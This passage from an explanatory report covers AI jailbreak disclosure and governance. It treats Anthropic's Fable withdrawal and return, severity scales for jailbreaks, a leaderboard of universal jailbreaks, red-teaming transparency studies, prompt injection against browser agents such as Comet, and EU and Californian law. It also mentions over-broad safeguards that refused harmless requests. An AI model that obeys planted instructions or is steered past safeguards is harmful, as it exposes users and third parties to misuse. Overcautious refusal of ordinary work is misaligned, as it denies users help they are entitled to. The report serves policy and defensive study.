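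Many users had complained before the withdrawal that the safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic acknowledged. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described the range of biology questions that Fable passed to Opus 4.8 as sometimes comically wide, and listed the 30-day data retention among the model's drawbacks. Techzine expected more frustration after the return.

On 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with the same safeguards as Fable, except that any user could ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 explains that this helps defenders, while the safeguards still block the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Less than a month after Fable's return, Anthropic was openly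 allowing much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get, though on a model less capable of attacks.

### What Anthropic promised the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments:

- Government partners will get early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. They can test the safeguards as well as the model, and Anthropic will assign technical staff to help them.
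- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also provide its threat intelligence reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and supply computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

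Anthropic set no amounts or deadlines for any of these. The first might not have prevented the June dispute, since the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The second deals more directly with what went wrong, because in June the two sides had no agreed procedure for handling a flaw found after release.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also blamed the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, in July. Levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

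A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four questions, and the total sets a minimum level, which the reviewer can raise but not lower. For example, the reviewer might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak has revealed a single extremely dangerous flaw in widely used software. CNAS had proposed a similar set of questions in June, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its own after Anthropic's.

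| What the reviewer asks | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How little effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No direct equivalent | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can others get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |

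CNAS also asks whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or through a long conversation or an agent's task.

Capability gain matters most in Anthropic's version. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

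If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the Fable bypass would also score CJS-0, even though it took little skill to use. An official who believed the technique could unlock Mythos-level abilities would score it much higher. A common scale would at least have shown both sides that they disagreed about capability gain. The scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement by itself, but a test on harder code could help.

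A developer that scores flaws in its own product has an interest in low scores. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process instead. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models and choose a response to match the risk. Responses could range from an ordinary repair to shutting off public access, with a middle option of limiting access to people who have proved their identity.

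Anthropic's plans for repairs are less detailed than its severity scale. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to cripple power grids or banks, it promised to start rolling out preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and has opened a channel on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable.

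The version from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has the best chance of becoming an industry standard. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the scheme's aim as a common method for measuring attempts to get around cybersecurity safeguards. Each of the four questions gets a score from 0 to 3, and the combined rating runs from low to critical. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the scheme strikingly similar to Anthropic's, but couldn't confirm that Anthropic helped to write it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the developer should still handle it through its normal procedures. The Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

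### How politics and export law shaped the response

After a bug report, Anthropic could not offer Fable to anyone for 18 full days. By its own count, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The severity of the flaw doesn't fully explain the response.

The order also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners were already using without the cybersecurity safeguards. A way around those safeguards gave these partners nothing new, so the government must have had a wider concern about who could use the model. Export law restricts people by nationality, so it suits that concern better than it suits the problem of a faulty classifier. It may also have been the quickest legal tool available. The order led to a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish its users by nationality.

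Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to make peace. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than fixing one jailbreak. This single case cannot show whether a company on better terms with the White House would have received more time, because it includes no such company for comparison.

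Tests after Fable's return suggest that its safeguards were not unusually weak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that a security nonprofit ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models in July. The nonprofit counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity or biology.

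| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The attacks combined publicly documented techniques, so a more inventive attacker might do better. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that this test failed to break, help with cyberattacks. The July test also included Anthropic's new classifier, so it doesn't measure the safeguards that Amazon faced. Still, the difference in cost is so large that the government's focus on Fable makes sense only if the model's abilities matter much more than how easily people can get past its safeguards.

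One person familiar with the events told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. By 1 July, OpenAI was holding back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models in favour of a gradual one. Techzine thought this was a reaction to the Fable case.

The threat of a shutdown makes the developer bear a much larger share of a flaw's cost, which should make it more willing to pay for repairs. But the threat encourages the right repairs only if the penalty depends on how dangerous the flaw is. A developer that fears losing its product over any embarrassing report has a reason to block whatever might appear in one, including useful work. Companies that find flaws in a partner's model may also hesitate to report them if doing so could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

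The government could withdraw Fable within hours because Anthropic runs the model on hosted services. It had no comparable way to recall Kimi K2.7, an open model that, in Anthropic's tests, found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit.

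## Surveys, disclosures and laws: what developers report and what they must do

Developers say they look for flaws to prevent harm. This may well be true, but a company that cared only about lawsuits, regulators or its reputation would say the same. Better evidence comes from what outsiders can observe, such as which results a company publishes, which it publishes only after somebody asks, and what the law requires. The order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market was very strong legal pressure, but most companies have never faced anything like it.

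Published records are also limited because they show only what companies disclose. A company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long report on a superficial test.

### What companies meant by red teaming

The amount of work behind a developer's report that it has red-teamed a model can vary widely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six early cases that companies or journalists had described publicly. These included OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, two versions of Claude and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organisations tested once, while others used each round of results to plan the next. Some looked for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.

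A vague goal was supposed to encourage variety, but testers with little time sometimes kept returning to a kind of failure that was easy to produce. If a bank gave its testers one hour to find anything harmful, they might collect 20 rude replies and never try to obtain another customer's account details.

The organisations also had no common standard for reporting what they found. They published examples of harmful behaviour in three of the six cases, and in one of those they published all 38,961 attacks. Some withheld their findings because publication could have helped attackers.

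At the time, a US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying who should do it or what should happen to the results. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They acknowledged that companies might be using it effectively in private. The six cases they studied came from a search of reports and news stories, so the cases don't show what was typical even then.

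Developers have since published much more detail, including success rates and the hours testers spent. But *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed research papers and found that definitions of attack success are still loose.

### What developers publish about their models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The models date from around May 2025 and include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

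The companies published much more about what their models can do than about what can go wrong.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it added in post-training | 8 |
| Which outside parties assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests done before release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
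| A risk test that outsiders can reproduce | 1 |

Good capability results help sell a model. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could make a company more likely to be sued by customers harmed by those risks. If they are right, liability gives a developer more reason to fix a flaw but also a reason to keep its findings private. Liability can't fully explain why some companies disclose less than others, because IBM can be sued too and published nearly everything. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the companies' own choices.

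The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, but the 2025 score is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the researchers had rewritten the test. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, some became stricter, and the index covered several companies for the first time. Participation is better evidence of a decline. For the 2024 edition, 14 companies wrote reports on their own practices, compared with seven for 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, also stopped disclosing how much energy it used to train its model.

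Some companies disclosed more because the index's researchers asked them to, even though the researchers had no legal power to require it. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions after such requests. An earlier study found that 16 companies had promised the Biden administration they would take measures to protect model weights from theft, and 11 of them had published nothing about those measures by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, in some cases because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies are different, and describing security measures doesn't make weights harder to steal.

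Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues think that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. This is a guess based on five companies. If it is correct, concern for reputation leads large developers to publish a moderate amount but no more.

### Testing the product as well as the model

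Companies publish even less about agents, which combine a model with tools and permission to act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. It included only agents that could do most of a task by themselves and that ordinary users could set up without programming.

| What the company discloses | Agents out of 30 |
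|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, usually for data security | 25 |
| A bug bounty or another way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A general safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

A missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran the test. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They also recorded only information about the agent itself, so Anthropic's tests of Claude weren't counted for a product built on Claude.

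This rule makes sense, even if it seems harsh, because a test of the model can't cover everything the agent does. A model might refuse to give a stranger a customer's address in a chat but send it when a planted instruction arrives through the agent's email tool. Nearly all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the companies that build on those models add their own tools, memory and permissions.

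Neumann and Singh think auditors miss these combinations when they test only the model or only the finished product. They want auditors to follow data through the whole chain and test how the system behaves when its configuration changes. They acknowledge that more openness carries a risk, since publishing a system prompt that contains safety rules could help somebody design a jailbreak.

Their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how many failures auditors miss. The agent index gives an idea of the opportunity for such failures. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that businesses use to build agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use of the tool, and its customers can't inspect the model.

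A bank would probably build its chatbot on a business platform of this sort, the type that disclosed the least. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 66% of the entries on the 13 business platforms, compared with 44% for the 12 chat products. Many of the platforms leave customers to set up optional safeguards. The bank then has to do much of the safety testing itself, knowing little about what others have already tested.

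The gap matters for products like Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which carries out tasks with almost no chance for the user to intervene. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no third-party test, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025, outside security researchers found several ways to make Comet follow instructions hidden in web pages. Publishing test results would have shown customers whether Perplexity had looked for these flaws, though it wouldn't have removed them.

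### What business customers ask for

If customers refused to buy untested models, developers would have a commercial reason to test them. The agent index offers indirect evidence of what business customers want. Companies documented a compliance standard for 25 of its 30 agents but published safety results for only five. The standards include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects information. Corporate buyers commonly ask for such certificates, so this pattern suggests they insist more on data security than on evidence about an agent's behaviour.

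Alternatively, buyers may care about the agent's behaviour but not know which document to ask for. A company can hire an auditor to check it against ISO 27001, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent test of whether an agent obeys planted instructions.

The transparency index shows a similar pattern. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. One company declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company focused on business customers, which is hard to reconcile with those results. But Amazon, which the index also classes as focused on businesses, scored 39, slightly below the average, so selling to businesses isn't enough by itself to make a company transparent.

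Researchers can also ask buyers directly. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asks people to imagine that their team is choosing a model for a chatbot, and to rank the kinds of transparency that would help. One option is a report that compares the model's accuracy, fairness and safety with those of other models. A high ranking for that option wouldn't show that safety matters to buyers, because they might want the report only for the accuracy figures. Respondents also don't have to pay for the options they rank highly, so a bank that chose a safer model at twice the price would be much stronger evidence that buyers value safety.

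Spending could show how seriously a developer takes safety, but companies rarely publish even the total cost of a model. Only IBM and Writer did so in the transparency index. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Post-training covers much more than safety, so safety accounts for an unknown part of that $2 million. Writer estimated its cost at $7 million to $8 million and divided it between computing and research, without a separate figure for safety.

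A figure for safety spending would also need careful interpretation. A filter that blocks bad answers makes a product both safer and more attractive to customers, so companies could reasonably differ on whether to count its cost as safety spending.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Laws can require tests that customers don't demand. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for foundation models on developers of models with "systemic risk". Such a risk arises from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or the harm it could do, and can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". The law is therefore partly about flaws that spread from one model to the products built on it.

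The AI Act's *Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which must include adversarial testing, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU;
- report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the computers that run it, against cyberattacks.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains which models these duties cover. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per weight for each piece of text. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion pieces of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that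 it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should be exempt. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, so it may change.

This threshold does not depend on how many people use the model, so a developer whose model exceeds it has the same duties with a thousand users as with a billion. That makes sense for a rule that must apply before release, when the developer knows how much computing it used but can only guess how many people will use the model. But a smaller model can fall below the threshold and still become part of thousands of products.

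The Commission can deal with this by designating a smaller model as a systemic risk. To do so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage from the Act, says these include the number of business users and end users, the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The recital also allows future thresholds to reflect how many users a model may affect. Wide use is therefore a reason to demand more safety work under EU law, although the Commission has to weigh it with the other criteria.

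The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before the duties began. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer if the model has systemic risk. Like liability, fines give a developer more reason to pay for repairs, provided it expects the Commission to fine it.

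The law puts far fewer duties on a company that adapts a model. In the Commission's interpretation, which isn't legally binding, a bank that fine-tunes a model becomes its legal provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the model in the example, that would be about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than a bank would need for a mortgage chatbot. This saves small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also means that the adversarial testing in Article 55 covers the developer's model and not the bank's finished chatbot, the same gap that Neumann and Singh describe.

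The developer must tell the bank what the model is for, how to connect it to other software and what kinds of data went into training. The Commission's summary of this documentation doesn't include the results of adversarial tests. The AI Office can obtain those results, but Article 55 requires it to keep them confidential. Regulators therefore learn much more than customers do, and the Act only partly solves the used-car problem, in which buyers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

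### California's law and promises that change

California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, in which they commit to certain tests and state what they will do if a model proves too dangerous. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

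People can hold a company to its framework only if they notice when the commitments change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu checked whether a reader would learn of each material change from the company's own announcement or list of changes.

Suppose a company promises in one version that it "will" test every model for help with biological weapons, and in the next says only that it "may". If the announcement doesn't mention these tests, the change is silent under both of Zhu's measures. If it says that the company has "updated its biological testing", readers know that something changed but not that the promise became weaker, so the change is silent under the strict measure but not the lenient one.

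Companies made 64% of material changes silently by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were silent about 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

The difference helps to separate two explanations for the omissions. If the people who write a list of changes do not know about every edit, they should miss weakened and strengthened promises about equally often. A company that wants to look responsible would more often leave out the weakened ones, which is the pattern Zhu found. The effect on readers is moderate. In 100 changes with Zhu's proportions, the companies' accounts would clearly identify about 22 weakenings and 12 strengthenings, so a reader would conclude that about 65% of changes weakened a promise, when the true figure was 75%.

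Some of Zhu's choices probably make the companies look worse. Zhu counted a revision as a weakening if it weakened one part of a commitment, even if it strengthened another. A Claude model did the first round of classification. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no other person classified the entries independently. A weaker commitment also doesn't always reduce safety, since a company may drop a test because it has become useless.

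Zhu argues that the Californian law requires the wrong document, because a justification can explain why a company revised its framework without listing what changed. Since version 2.2 of its main safety policy, Anthropic has gone further by publishing a copy of every revision with the changes marked. In the one such revision that Zhu traced in full, this copy marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two.

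The law seems to have affected what companies promise. In a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic commits to publish a list of changes, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update. This commitment repeats the wording of the Californian law almost exactly, which is unusually direct evidence of legal pressure. But Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions, so readers can't check its list of changes against them.

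### Safety or reputation?

Staufer and colleagues see a mild form of "safety-washing" in the agents' records, because companies publish general principles but choose which evidence to reveal. Together with Zhu's results and the charge of security theatre, this makes a reasonable case that some disclosure exists mainly to reassure people. A general framework takes little effort to write, and few customers can tell whether the tests behind it were any good.

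But selective publication doesn't show that companies do safety work only for appearances. Companies run bug bounties or other reporting programmes for 18 of the 30 agents, although they publish safety results for only five. A company that invites outsiders to report flaws probably wants at least some of them found, even if it would rather not discuss them in public. Many of these programmes cover only ordinary software bugs, so they are weaker evidence that the company wants to hear about problems with the agent's behaviour.

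Concern for reputation can also lead to real repairs. If a bank fixes its chatbot only to avoid a newspaper story, its customers still get a better chatbot. The motive becomes a problem when a flaw is unlikely to embarrass anyone, or when an easy announcement would protect the bank's reputation as effectively as a repair would. Outsiders can make such an announcement less effective by asking for results that are hard to produce without doing the work, such as how many attacks succeeded before and after a fix.

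Developers reply that publishing detailed results can help attackers. That is true of the text of a working jailbreak, but the objection is much weaker for summary figures. For example, Anthropic published how often its classifiers stopped attacks and how often they refused harmless requests, and an attacker can't build a jailbreak from either number.
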